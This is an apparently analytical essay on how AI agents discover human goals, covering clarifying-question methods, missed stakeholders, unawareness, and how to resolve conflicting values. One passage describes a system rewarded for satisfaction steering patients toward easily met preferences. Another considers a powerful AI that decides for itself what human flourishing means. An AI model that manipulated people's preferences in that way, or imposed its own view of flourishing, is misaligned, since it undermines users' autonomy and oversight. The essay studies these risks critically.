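In simulated mazes of 4 by 4 squares, the method asked 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, 22–41% fewer than the 3.7 to 4.8 asked by a robot that checked every bottleneck. In three of the four kinds of 8-by-8 maze, it asked about 3 questions instead of nearly 12, but narrowing down the possibilities took more than five minutes of computation. The simulated user always recognised an unstated requirement correctly. Tulli and colleagues have yet to test the method on people.

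The method also penalizes questions so heavily that the system will take any detour to avoid asking one. That suits a user who is very hard to reach, but a nurse would probably rather answer a question than wait twenty minutes for an urgent drug. Accounting for the value of time would bring the method closer to REVOIR.

People may not have settled goals for an agent to uncover. Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* (2025) describes GOOD (Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue), a method from Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The agent lists goals the user might have, ranks them by likelihood, asks clarifying questions, and acts only once it is less uncertain. In the group's experiments, people often changed their preferences during the conversation, for instance after learning what the agent could do.

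Schmidt Sciences funds the work and gives no figures for how well GOOD performs, so its account is weak evidence that the method makes agents safer. But the observation about changing goals matters for all these methods. In REVOIR's model, the user has one hidden intent that stays the same throughout the conversation. If a nurse forms a preference only after the assistant shows her two schedules, an early question can't uncover it, and the assistant may learn more by offering a draft.

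### Several agents and one person

A question that is worthwhile for one agent may still be a poor use of a person's time if ten other agents are waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (October 2026) study this problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. They imagine a procurement manager whose agents each handle a different purchase and lack one detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The detail may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, an agent can search those records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing detail. It can also leave a question for the manager, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

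Let *p* be the chance that the detail is in the records and *α* the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches,

P(the next search succeeds) = *p* × *α* × (1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p* × (1 − *α*)^*k*)

If *p* is 60% and *α* is 50%, the chance that the next search finds the detail starts at 30% and falls to 21%, 14%, 8% and 4% as searches fail, because each failure makes it more likely that the detail was never written down.

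An agent with no other work can continue searching while its question waits for the manager. Doing so is worthwhile when

P(the next search succeeds) × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / *a*) > cost of a search

where *a* is the chance that the manager is available in any period. Suppose an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1 and the manager is available half the time. The agent should keep searching as long as the chance of success is above 3.3%, so it gives up after five failures. If a search succeeds before then, the agent withdraws its question and saves the manager the trouble of answering.

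When the agent should ask depends on how disruptive the notification is. With the same numbers, it should ask immediately if the disruption is scored at 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would take time away from the work. In one of their examples, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added, although the agent behaves optimally in both cases.

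The best order for answering questions also depends on which other tasks are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but its missing detail is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its missing detail probably isn't in the records. If those are the only tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the manager can resolve, she should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, because a successful search would free her for C sooner. No score based on each task alone can give the right order in both situations.

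Calculating the best plan for many agents takes too long, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from pairs of tasks. For each pair, they calculate how much greater the total loss is when the tasks share the manager than when each has its own. For example, two agents might be unable to do anything without an answer, with each period of delay adding a loss of 4 for one and 1 for the other. If the manager is available half the time, the less urgent task will wait two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a loss of 2. Their policy adds up these extra losses when it decides what each agent should do.

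In tests on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. On average, its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than asking in random order, and 29% lower than searching once before asking. It was only about 1% lower than that of an otherwise identical policy that ignored shared attention. That difference grew to 12% in simulations with 48 tasks, so coordination seems to matter mainly when many agents depend on one person.

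Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with language-model agents that chose suppliers from documents. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, their policy cost 11% less on average than the version that ignored shared attention. This figure is imprecise because the results varied widely across only ten sets of tasks, but it is close to the 9% their model predicted. A script played the manager and always answered correctly. The agents made no mistakes in reading documents or choosing suppliers, so the test shows the effect of coordination but not how that effect would change with less reliable agents.

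In the model, an agent can't act on a guess and repair the mistake later, the option that REVOIR handles well. The model also assumes that designers know how often searches succeed and how often the manager is available. When the researchers supplied wrong values, the cost averaged at most 0.74% above the best possible, but it was 10% above in one case.

Some workplaces already have to ration this attention, and Wang and colleagues cite two examples. The restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change when its AI customer-service agents refer cases to staff if few are available. In an internal study at the AI company Anthropic, employees described juggling requests from agents and building tools to sort them. These examples show that agents compete for people's attention, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for how often deployed agents ask about goals.

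The rate at which an agent asks about goals would be useful but hard to interpret. An agent that asks once in 50 tasks might have excellent records, or it might be guessing. To tell which, a company would need to record how often each agent asked, how often users later reversed what it did, and how serious its mistakes were when it didn't ask. The company would also need to compare similar tasks, because Wang and colleagues' results imply that two well-designed agents could ask at very different rates.

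### Questions about people nobody has mentioned

Most of these experiments test whether an agent can work out what one user means, and that user is usually a program. In REVOIR's tests, a model given the intended meaning or the user's preferences answered the questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their question-answering simulator with human judges, who agreed with it in 72 of 89 cases on whether to accept an answer. That agreement is reassuring, but the simulated user still knows what she wants and can say so when asked.

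Discovering a new stakeholder is a different task. The ward's system could ask the manager good questions about treatment and routine checks, meet all her goals, and never learn that the chaplain objects to leaving dying patients alone. Every test here would count that as a success, because the score depends only on the user's goal.

A value-of-information method could in principle handle this by considering a question such as "Who else would this schedule affect?" But REVOIR would have trouble estimating the question's value, because its language model would have to simulate the answer by proposing the missing person, and it can't propose someone it has no hint of. The system could instead estimate the value from how often earlier inquiries have revealed someone new and how much that has improved the result, as a design team does when valuing its next interview.

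To decide when to ask, the system needs a record of earlier inquiries in similar settings. The manager may not know which stakeholders have been left out either, so the system might have to ask a porter or a relative. They never agreed to supervise it, and answering takes up their time.

A fair test would involve several people, including at least one who could be harmed by the plan and whom the user never mentions. Researchers could let each agent ask the same number of questions and count how many agents learn about that person before acting. They should score each plan by its effect on everyone involved, since the user might be happy with a plan that harms someone else.

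## Which goals can inquiry miss altogether?

Inquiry can miss any goal that none of its sources would mention, no matter how many questions are asked. Cassel raised this objection to his own proposal on 11 April 2017, five days after publishing it. He wrote that the nonparametric intuition was correct but could be "cripplingly misguided" on its own, because every source that seems relevant may omit a significant consequence.

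Suppose the hospital-chair team chooses a fabric coating that kills germs, and a little of it comes off whenever the contractor washes the covers. The coating passes through the sewage works and poisons mussels in the river. The nurses, patients and porters don't know about this, and the laundry staff, if asked, would talk about how fast the covers dry. The team could interview everyone in the hospital without learning about the mussels.

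### Why a falling discovery rate is no comfort

The statistical estimates of what a search has missed cover only goals that somebody would eventually name. If each report names one goal, the discovery rate is the sum, over all goals not yet named, of the chance *p* that the next report names that goal:

discovery rate = Σ *p* (over goals not yet named)

For the mussels, *p* is zero. Adding a hundred more goals with a *p* of zero would not change the sum or the counts of goals heard once or twice that the estimates are based on.

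Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that the chair does some serious harm that no respondent would mention. It then holds 50 interviews that reveal nothing new. Since

P(50 dry interviews | silent harm) = P(50 dry interviews | no silent harm)

its estimate should still be 20%. A dry spell can be strong evidence about how varied people's answers are, but it is no evidence about what they would all leave out.

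This also affects the cost/risk equilibrium, which compares the cost of another interview with the harm it might prevent. Under this rule, the team correctly stops interviewing, because no interview would help the mussels. But the team could easily take "another interview isn't worth £500" to mean "the chair is probably safe". If the silent harm would cost £1 million to put right, the team faces an expected loss of £200,000 when it follows the rule and acts.

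A different method can reveal harm that interviews miss. A chemist who tests the wash water would probably find the coating in an afternoon, but nobody has given the team a reason to hire one. A team that uses only one method learns only about the goals that method can reveal.

### Future people, animals and ecosystems

Future people can't answer questions, and others can speak for them only about dangers that somebody already understands. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) gives the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, which dates from 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Climate change is now one of the best reasons for having chosen water, but it played no part in the decision. Scientists had discovered the greenhouse effect in the 19th century, but the damage from emissions became fairly widely known only in the 1970s. Someone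 who consulted every Icelander in 1904, and appointed an advocate for their great-grandchildren, would very probably have heard nothing about climate change.

We can learn what animals and plants need by observing them, but only if we think to look. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who asks only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and never considers that it might eat native plants instead. The real release ended well, and the moth eradicated the cactus, but some other pest controls introduced to Australia turned out badly.

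Someone also has to decide what counts as harming an ecosystem. Cleaner, colder water might help the river's trout but starve another species. A survey can record both effects, but it can't show whether people should want the change.

Sometimes people know their goal but don't know about a causal link that affects it. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors wanted to avoid infecting their patients, but neither they nor anyone they could have asked knew that the bowls were connected to infection.

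### Staying grounded

Cassel accepts that in some cases nobody can do better. But he thinks a searcher always has one piece of background knowledge, which is that all flourishing depends on material conditions. "Staying grounded" in those conditions is a way to notice that important information is missing and go looking for it. Not knowing every goal, he points out, is different from not knowing any. People depend on the world in ways that give them at least these goals:

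- a secure supply of the inputs they need
- proper processing of their wastes
- maintenance of the environmental conditions that support them

He illustrates the usual failure with a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion, "Man's Garbage To Have Much More Significant Effect On Planet Than He Will".

The chair team can turn these goals into questions that no respondent has to answer, such as what goes into the chair and where it comes from, and what comes off the chair and where that goes. Following the coating from the covers to the laundry, the drain and the river gives the team its reason to hire the chemist. Cassel's 2014 list of generic goals already included ecological impact, but by 2017 he believed that nobody could responsibly ignore the goals that come from material conditions.

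The checklist would have had mixed results in the historical cases. Asking about the moth's inputs leads quickly to asking what it will eat when the cactus is gone. In Iceland, asking where the coal smoke goes would probably have raised concerns about soot but not climate. A cautious planner might have suspected any very large release without being able to say why, but that rule would have condemned many harmless things too. In Panama, the bowls used only water and produced no obvious waste, so a review of inputs and wastes would probably have passed them. Comparing fever rates in beds with and without bowls might have exposed the problem. Grounding therefore extends the search to parties who can't speak, but it works best when people already understand the causes.

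### Who decides what flourishing is?

The checklist doesn't rank its goals against other goals. Suppose the coating prevents ten infections a year. Filtering half of it from the wash water costs £10,000, and filtering 99% costs £300,000. The team now knows that waste matters, but not which filter counts as "proper" or how many infections it should accept to protect the mussels.

The checklist also needs a beneficiary, because the paperclip program could follow it faultlessly for itself by securing steel, clearing slag and keeping its factory dry. The program needs electricity but not breathable air. Cassel wants a superintelligence to have ready access to facts about its own and people's material conditions, but a program could use those facts to starve people as well as to feed them. He therefore also gives the superintelligence a description of the conditions under which "current participants"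 flourish, and a goal of promoting their flourishing when it is clear how to do so and the flourishing will not happen by itself.

This helps with the largest gap in his first essay, which never explained why a machine would adopt the goals it found. But it relies on a goal that somebody has formulated in advance, a method he doubted in that essay. If this goal has a loophole, leaving the list of further goals open does not remove it.

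The goal of "flourishing" seems the most likely to contain a loophole. Cassel imagines agents whose abilities exceed ours as much as ours exceed those of mice, and hopes they will be ecologists who want us to flourish in our natural ways of life. They would leave some wilderness unaltered, partly so that they could watch how we choose to live. Elsewhere, they would meet our needs in return for our help in managing resources. But an ecologist who wants mice to thrive usually has the population in mind, and may accept that owls eat some of them. Cassel's exchange of needs for participation could describe a good job or the way a well-run farm treats its animals, and the powerful agent would decide which. It would also judge whether the means were clear and whether people could manage without it.

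Cassel sees some of the danger, remarking that many living creatures might find today's human systems wanting by this standard. He suggests that people practise good stewardship, so that new systems have a proper example when they try to understand what goals should be like, but he doesn't explain why a superintelligence would follow it. He finds it hard to say what a superintelligence would consider its own flourishing, but hopes it will see a creative challenge in sustaining and extending the ecology that allowed it to emerge.

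A narrower version looks safer. Designers could treat material conditions as a reason for the machine to stop and consult people, without giving it the objective of promoting flourishing. If the paperclip program found that a new process would warm a river, it would have to report this before going ahead, but it would not have to decide what a flourishing river is. However, almost every action uses or discards something, so the designers would need thresholds to keep the program from stopping constantly.

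### Goals that change

Estimates of missing goals also assume that the goals do not change. Cassel says that his 2014 paper does not deal directly with domains that are subject to change, and suggests that it might be extended to handle unknown rates of change among unknown factors. The omission matters because his statistical models require that the order of the reports makes no difference, which is far from true if, for example, a hospital starts admitting sicker patients halfway through a study.

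Suppose the team received 200 reports before the change, and every goal in them came up at least twice. Of the ten reports since the change, three each name a different goal that nobody had mentioned before. Dividing these three once-only goals by all 210 reports gives a discovery rate of 1.4%, but new goals are now appearing in 30% of reports. Including the old reports makes the list of goals look almost complete, although the team has barely started learning about the new situation.

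If goals keep changing, the number of undiscovered ones never falls to zero. Suppose staff form three new goals a year, and an annual review finds half of those missing from the list. After several years, the number missing just before each review settles at

new goals between reviews / share that a review finds = 3 / 0.5 = 6

Each review reduces the number of missing goals from six to three, and it climbs back to six over the following year. If reviews took place every six months and still found half the missing goals, the number would vary between 1.5 and three. The team therefore has to decide how often to return as well as when to stop. This fits Cassel's advice to keep looking while acting, although his measures don't give an interval between reviews.

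Changing goals are another reason for grounding, because basic needs are more stable than what people want from a particular tool. For example, nurses may want something different from their scheduling software after its next update, but their patients will still need clean water.

### Goals that the inquiry creates

An interview can also create the goals it is supposed to find. Suppose an AI system asks a ward manager what she wants. She says "shorter waits", and confirms this when the system asks whether she is sure. If the system assumes that she already knows her true goal, it will treat her confirmation as final and may pursue shorter waits at the expense of nearly everything else.

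The system would do better to assume that her answer is a simplification that works in ordinary situations. It would then look for cases in which waits are short but the things that usually accompany short waits are missing. For example, it could ask whether she would still want shorter waits if nurses achieved them by no longer explaining treatments. She might never have considered this, and might work out her view only as she answers. In that case, the earlier questions didn't miss her goal, because she hadn't finished forming it.

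Cassel's description of design allows for this, perhaps unintentionally. Besides discovery activities, he lists activities in which stakeholders attempt "alignment and persuasion", and he says a good set of methods will serve both purposes. A designer who persuades the porters that they want wheels can then record wheels as one of their goals.

If questions create goals, the discovery rate partly measures how inventive the interviewer is. A team could test whether they do by randomly dividing similar people into two groups and asking both the same questions in opposite orders. If one group reports goals that the other doesn't, more often than chance would explain, the order of the questions is affecting what people want, or at least what they say they want.

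The problem is more serious with a machine whose success depends on satisfying people, because it could lead them towards goals that are easy to satisfy. A system that can't arrange enough family visits might convince patients that they prefer video calls. The designers could count a new goal only if people still hold it a week later, after hearing the case against it. That would exclude goals that came from a passing suggestion, but not goals that came from very skilful persuasion.

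### Possibilities that nobody has considered

A manager may be uncertain whether a new schedule will reduce falls, yet unaware that it might leave dying patients without company because she has never thought of it. Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By this definition, someone can be unaware of a danger because they lack the concept or because they have forgotten it.

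Ordinary Bayesian learning narrows a set of possibilities and never adds to it. Karni and Vierø offer a rule for adding to it. They begin with the acts someone could choose and the consequences those acts might have. A state of the world specifies what each act would lead to, so two acts and two consequences give four states (2²). Discovering a third consequence raises the number of states from four to nine (3²). Discovering a third act instead raises it from four to eight (2³), because each old state splits in two.

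Their rule, reverse Bayesianism, is that a discovery leaves the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged. If *A* and *B* are two old possibilities that can't both be true, and P₊ is the probability after the discovery, then

P(*A*) / P(*B*) = P₊(*A*) / P₊(*B*)

Suppose the manager gives the schedule a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of changing nothing. The chaplain then makes her aware of a third outcome, serious neglect, and she gives it a 20% chance. The rule reduces the other two to 48% and 32%, which keeps their odds at 3 to 2.

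Reverse Bayesianism also covers the case of the beds in Panama, where the doctors knew about the bowls and about yellow fever but considered a connection between them impossible. Under Bayes' rule the probability of that connection would stay at zero, but under reverse Bayesianism it can rise while the probabilities of everything else fall proportionally. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the result so that a discovery can also eliminate states that had seemed possible.

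Reverse Bayesianism does not supply the manager's 20%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of new events, and reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply a starting probability either. The comparison is fair, but the manager still needs that number to decide whether to withdraw the schedule.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality, because a newly noticed possibility may be relevant to the comparison between old ones. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity, and when Einstein introduced it, they had reason to change the odds between claims they were already comparing. Similarly, suppose a pilot on a ward shows fewer reported falls, and the manager thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that falls really decreased. Someone then points out that the new tablets might have made falls harder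 to report. Even without evidence that they did, there is now another explanation for the figures, and 3 to 1 looks too high. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible in more restricted settings, such as those where each new possibility excludes all the old ones.

### Planning for a surprise

Reverse Bayesianism describes how to revise beliefs after a surprise but not how to prepare for one. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), the economists Karni and Vierø call the decision makers in their earlier model "myopic" because they always act as though they have thought of everything. The newer model adds a "none of the above" outcome and assigns it a probability and a utility.

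Their example is a choice between an old medicine and a new one that is more effective but could have unforeseen side effects. Suppose the old one succeeds 70% of the time and fails 30% of the time. The new one succeeds 80% of the time, fails 10% of the time and does something unforeseen 10% of the time. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unforeseen outcome *u*, the new medicine is better when

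0.8 + 0.1 × *u* > 0.7

so the patient should take it if *u* is greater than −1. In other words, she should refuse it only if she expects an unforeseen effect to be at least as far below failure as success is above it.

The model doesn't determine what *u* should be. Karni and Vierø interpret it as a person's attitude to the unknown, which may be fear or excitement. They also allow a discovery to change how much people think remains unknown. Finding a new region of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA opened up new questions. This is more flexible than the Chinese restaurant process with a known concentration parameter, in which every further report lowers the chance of something new.

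Steele and Stefánsson also recommend including the unknown in the decision. They use a "subjective catch-all", an abstract possibility that stands for things a person suspects they may later be able to describe. Their main example is solar radiation management, a technique that might slow or reverse climate change but whose global effects scientists can't yet predict. A policymaker could prefer to use it in every situation she can describe and still reasonably decline. Suppose that using it would be better than not using it by 10 in all the situations she can describe, and that there is a 5% chance of some other situation in which it would be worse by 300. The expected advantage is then

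0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5

Such caution is consistent with maximising expected utility. It also depends on comparing possible surprises on both sides, because not using the technique leaves the world exposed to any unforeseen effects of warming. Surprises can also be welcome, as when people go to film festivals partly hoping to discover directors they have never heard of.

A catch-all would give the ward's AI system a reason to consult people even when it can't describe any harm its schedule might do. But the catch-all works only for someone who already suspects that something is missing. Steele and Stefánsson note that nobody can plan for a particular discovery, or anticipate one they don't even vaguely suspect.

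A team could use experience to set the numbers for a catch-all. Suppose three of the last 20 hospital systems did serious harm that no one had mentioned before launch. The team might then start with about a 15% chance that its own system will do the same. This is the only estimate that can include goals that no interview revealed, because it counts harms people discovered afterwards by other means. It is probably too low, since it excludes harms that nobody has noticed yet, such as harm to mussels, which people can easily overlook for 20 years.

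### Knowledge that designers cannot gather

In other cases, somebody does know what matters, but the designers have no practical way to collect that knowledge. Mökander (2021), in *On the Limits of Design*, applies an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek to AI. Knowledge is spread across society, so a designer has to rely on other people to use knowledge that no central authority has. Hayek distinguished orders that someone constructs from orders that emerge from many people's separate actions, and he thought the emergent ones were hard to understand and harder to control.

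Suppose the nurses on a ward sometimes swap shifts so that a patient who speaks only Polish can talk to someone at night. They have never considered this a policy, so they might not mention it in an interview about scheduling. The arrangement also changes with each patient, and by the time a designer had recorded it, the patient would have gone home. If an AI system fixed every shift centrally, the swaps would stop and nobody would know which goal had been lost. Letting nurses swap shifts would protect the goal without anyone having to discover it.

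Better data collection only partly answers this argument. Mökander agrees that digital technology offers new ways to gather information, but he expects the environment it creates to be even harder to design than earlier ones. He supports this with conceptual reasons rather than measurements. He advises introducing designs gradually, letting the people they affect help modify the rules, and leaving room for chance discoveries.

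Leaving decisions to local people has limits too. Mökander rejects a policy of leaving things alone, citing Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", in which people reasonably pollute the air as long as they suffer no loss themselves. If each ward could choose its own fabric coating, each might choose the strongest, because none would bear the loss in the river. The hospital would do well to let its nurses swap shifts, but it should probably not let each ward decide which substances it releases into the drains.

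## What remains to be decided when the discovered goals conflict?

People still have to decide whose goals count, how much each goal counts, and who chooses when nobody will compromise. Discovering more goals doesn't settle these questions. Once the ward's staff learn that dying patients need company, they have another need to meet with the same 12 hours of nursing time. Four hours for each task was the best division in the earlier example only under the assumption that the three tasks were equally valuable and could be measured on one scale. The chaplain and an emergency doctor could agree on every fact about the ward and still reject that assumption.

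Cassel's 2014 definition of a stakeholder covers a porter, a patient and the finance director, but it doesn't give them relative weights. He also recognises that some goals may be incommensurable. For example, a daughter may refuse to say how much sooner strangers would have to be treated to make up for her father dying alone. Interviewers can learn that she refuses, but further interviews won't establish how to weigh one goal against the other.

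### Whose losses count, and who pays for inquiry?

Even the decision to stop looking for goals depends on whose interests count. Suppose each interview costs the hospital £500 and takes half a day of somebody's unpaid time, worth £300 to that person. On average, a new goal lets the hospital avoid £2,000 of its own losses, and saves patients and relatives from another £18,000. With a concentration parameter of 2, the cost/risk equilibrium could fall in any of these places:

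| Losses counted | Costs counted | Interviews before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's (£2,000) | The hospital's (£500) | 6 |
| Everyone's (£20,000) | The hospital's (£500) | 78 |
| Everyone's (£20,000) | Everyone's (£800) | 48 |

A patients' charity that paid for the interviews, and counted only the losses to patients and relatives, would stop after 70.

Counting only the hospital's interests can make the search too long as well as too short. Suppose software cut the hospital's cost to £5 per interview, but each interview still took as much of people's time. A hospital that ignored everyone else would hold 798 interviews, using about £239,000 worth of other people's time. It should stop after 130 if everyone's losses and costs are counted.

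*Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system serves the goals of whoever operates it, from social alignment, which also considers its effects on everyone else. The hospital that stops after six interviews could have a system with excellent direct alignment. If the hospital mainly wants to save money, learning its goals more accurately might even make the system worse for patients.

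AI companies face this conflict too. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version of the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, with the broad objectives of assisting developers and users, benefiting humanity, and reflecting well on OpenAI. The second objective covers people who may never use the product, such as content creators and the general public. If a user asks for a close imitation of a living illustrator's style, the first objective favours helping, but the second may not. Listing both objectives shows that they can conflict, but someone still has to decide between them.

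### Three rules and three schedules

One way to resolve a conflict is to choose a rule for combining people's interests and then apply it. Suppose the ward has 20 patients who need urgent treatment and two who are dying. Its AI system proposes three schedules. The numbers show how much better or worse off each patient would be than under the present schedule, assuming for now that a common scale exists:

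| Schedule | Each urgent patient | Each dying patient | Total for all 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −8 | 104 |
| B | +4 | +2 | 84 |
| C | +2.5 | +3 | 56 |

Schedule A has the highest total, and Schedule C is best for whichever group does worst. A standard model of negotiation from the mathematician John Nash selects Schedule B. It multiplies the two groups' gains over what they would have without an agreement, and picks the schedule with the highest product. The product is 8 for B and 7.5 for C, while the dying patients would refuse A. People could accept all the numbers in the table and still disagree about which schedule to choose, because they disagree about the rule for choosing.

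The common scale is also hard to justify. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* stresses how hard it is to compare well-being between people, and mentions the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much more from everything than anyone else that its interests decide every total. The problem also arises in less extreme cases, such as the ward's. If the dying patients' numbers should all be ten times larger, the totals become −40, 120 and 110, and B replaces A as the best schedule.

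The negotiated result doesn't have this problem, because multiplying one group's numbers by ten makes both products ten times larger, and B still has the larger product. This is a good argument for negotiated plans, since the two groups don't have to agree on how one person's suffering compares with another's.

But the result of a negotiation depends heavily on what happens if it fails. Suppose the hospital announces that schedule A will take effect unless both groups agree on something else. The urgent patients would lose by moving to B or C, so they would refuse, and A would take effect. The hospital would have largely decided the outcome by choosing the default. The dying patients would also need someone to negotiate for them.

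The essay doubts that universal moral agreement is possible, or even useful for alignment. It favours a variety of AI systems that reflect different people's considered values, keep within boundaries, and cooperate with one another and humans. That might avoid imposing one moral theory on everybody. But it wouldn't remove the conflict on the ward, where two patients, each represented by their own system, would still need the same nurse.

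### The case for dissent

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone can't resolve such conflicts. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where the system could learn what it doesn't yet know, such as how often relatives want to visit, from normative indeterminacy, where people have no prior standard or consensus for it to learn. If the hospital has never settled whether keeping a dying patient company can give way to faster treatment, watching the nurses more closely may reveal only that they disagree.

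Some of these choices involve what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity. Two options are on a par if they matter to a similar degree but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal. One sign of parity is that a small improvement doesn't decide the matter. If schedules A and C were equal in value, adding a free cup of tea to C would make it the better choice, but hardly anyone would find the tea a persuasive reason to choose C. Chang developed the idea for a single person weighing options. Dobbe and colleagues apply it to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

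They compare three common responses, using the old puzzle of which grain of sand, once somebody removes it, turns a heap into something else:

- Perhaps the heap has an exact boundary that people don't know. The corresponding response in AI is to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, as Russell proposes. Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour may be hard to observe, and that watching people closely enough may amount to surveillance.
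- Perhaps nothing in the world fixes a boundary. The corresponding response is to accept that values are plural and refuse systems that force them into one ranking. But it is unclear how refusal alone would lead to a fairer arrangement.
- Perhaps the boundary depends on how a community uses the word. The corresponding response is to adjust a system until its results are fair by some agreed definition, which leaves open whose definition to use.

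Dobbe and colleagues want to add a fourth kind of feedback, dissent, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson considers characteristic of modern democracies. They define it as deliberate feedback that is unlike any the system has received before and that challenges the basis of an existing consensus. For example, a nurse is dissenting if she says that the system shouldn't rank patients against each other at all. She couldn't express this objection by giving tonight's schedule a star rating, which would only supply another data point.

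They want channels for such objections throughout development, because a different dilemma arises at each stage:

1. When deciding what the system is for, developers need to include enough people to be legitimate but also reach a workable decision.
2. When choosing what the system represents, they may leave out something that people want to debate, or represent it in a way that prevents debate. For example, recording company for the dying as "non-clinical hours" would treat it as optional.
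3. When optimising the system, they have to check both that it meets its specification and that it works properly in its real setting.
4. Once the system is running, people need to be able to leave it (exit) or change it (voice). Someone in a hospital bed can't easily leave, so voice matters more.

Developers should resolve disagreements in advance only if the system couldn't operate otherwise, and leave the rest to stakeholders. If dissent persists, Dobbe and colleagues want to preserve the option of not building the system. The fallback in a negotiation is then to build no system, which protects the dying patients from schedule A becoming the default.

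### The reply from aggregation

A defender of aggregation could answer that the ward needs a schedule tonight. While people deliberate, some schedule will be in force, and it will favour some goals over others even if nobody has written down the weights. A published formula at least lets a relative see that keeping her father company counts for a tenth as much as a routine check, and complain about it. Dissent also tends to come from people with time, confidence and good English.

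Dobbe and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual, so they support it with argument rather than trials of dissent channels. I find their case strongest against treating a rule as final and weaker against using one provisionally. A hospital could apply a published rule tonight, take objections, and set a date to revise it. The main disagreement is about how to handle an objection that doesn't fit the rule. The nurse who rejects ranking would want the hospital to reconsider what the system is for, while someone fully committed to aggregation would ask her to express her objection as a number and add it to the total.

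### Who loses when a system fills in the gaps?

Many systems avoid both deliberation and explicit aggregation by guessing what people want. Someone who asks an image generator for a flag beside the Eiffel Tower will probably get a French one, which saves them some typing. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question*, examine who loses when a system bases such guesses on patterns in the population.

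In their model, each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences, and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Each individual preference departs from the group's usual one with probability *p*. The system knows these patterns but not which group a user belongs to. It can ask about *k* preferences before guessing the rest. If it then guesses *B* of them wrong,

user's benefit = *n* − *k* − *B*

so answering a question costs the user as much as a wrong guess.

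Suppose a hospital assistant writes letters to patients, who each have ten preferences about tone, length and detail. Four-fifths of them belong to the larger group, and *p* is 10%. If the assistant asks nothing, it should write every letter in the larger group's style. It then gets one preference wrong on average for patients in that group and nine wrong for everyone else. If it asks one question, it can use the answer to guess which group the patient belongs to:

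| | Larger group (80%) | Smaller group (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.00 | 1.00 | 7.40 |
| One question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

An assistant that decided whether to ask based on the average value of information would ask nothing, because asking lowers the average benefit by 0.02. One patient in five would then get a letter that is wrong in almost every respect. Asking would help this smaller group enormously, but it would make the larger group worse off, because its members would have to answer a question they didn't need and the assistant would occasionally misclassify them.

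Park and colleagues show that the right policy depends on how much the designer dislikes inequality, and that asking more questions can reduce inequality. Guessing also makes outputs more alike in the respects that users leave unspecified. Their model is deliberately simple, with only two groups, individuals who depart from their group's tastes independently, and a system that knows the population's preferences accurately. A patient from a third group that the designers hadn't noticed could answer the question honestly and still get the wrong letter.

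Asking works for the letters because each patient can have a different one. But the ward's patients have to share one schedule, so asking them more questions may only reveal more conflict.

Finding out how people rate the goals also takes more work as the number of people and goals grows. If no rating helps to predict any other, learning how 30 people rate 40 goals takes at least 30 × 40 = 1,200 judgements. Doubling both the people and the goals quadruples that. If each person instead has to compare all 780 pairs of goals, the total is 30 × 780 = 23,400.

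A team can ask fewer questions by predicting some answers from others, but this disadvantages people who don't fit the pattern. Or it can propose a schedule and hear only from those who object, which takes much less work but risks treating silence as consent. Even after the team finds out what everyone thinks, it may still have disagreements to resolve.

### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a public survey about the rules the company's models follow. The roughly 1,000 respondents lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their answers in their native language.

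Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses, gave their reasons, scored some criteria for a good answer and could add criteria of their own. They didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

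They agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people endorse the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may come from that earlier training. An average can also hide a minority that disagrees much more often. If four-fifths of people agreed with the rankings 90% of the time and the rest only 40%, the average would still be 80%.

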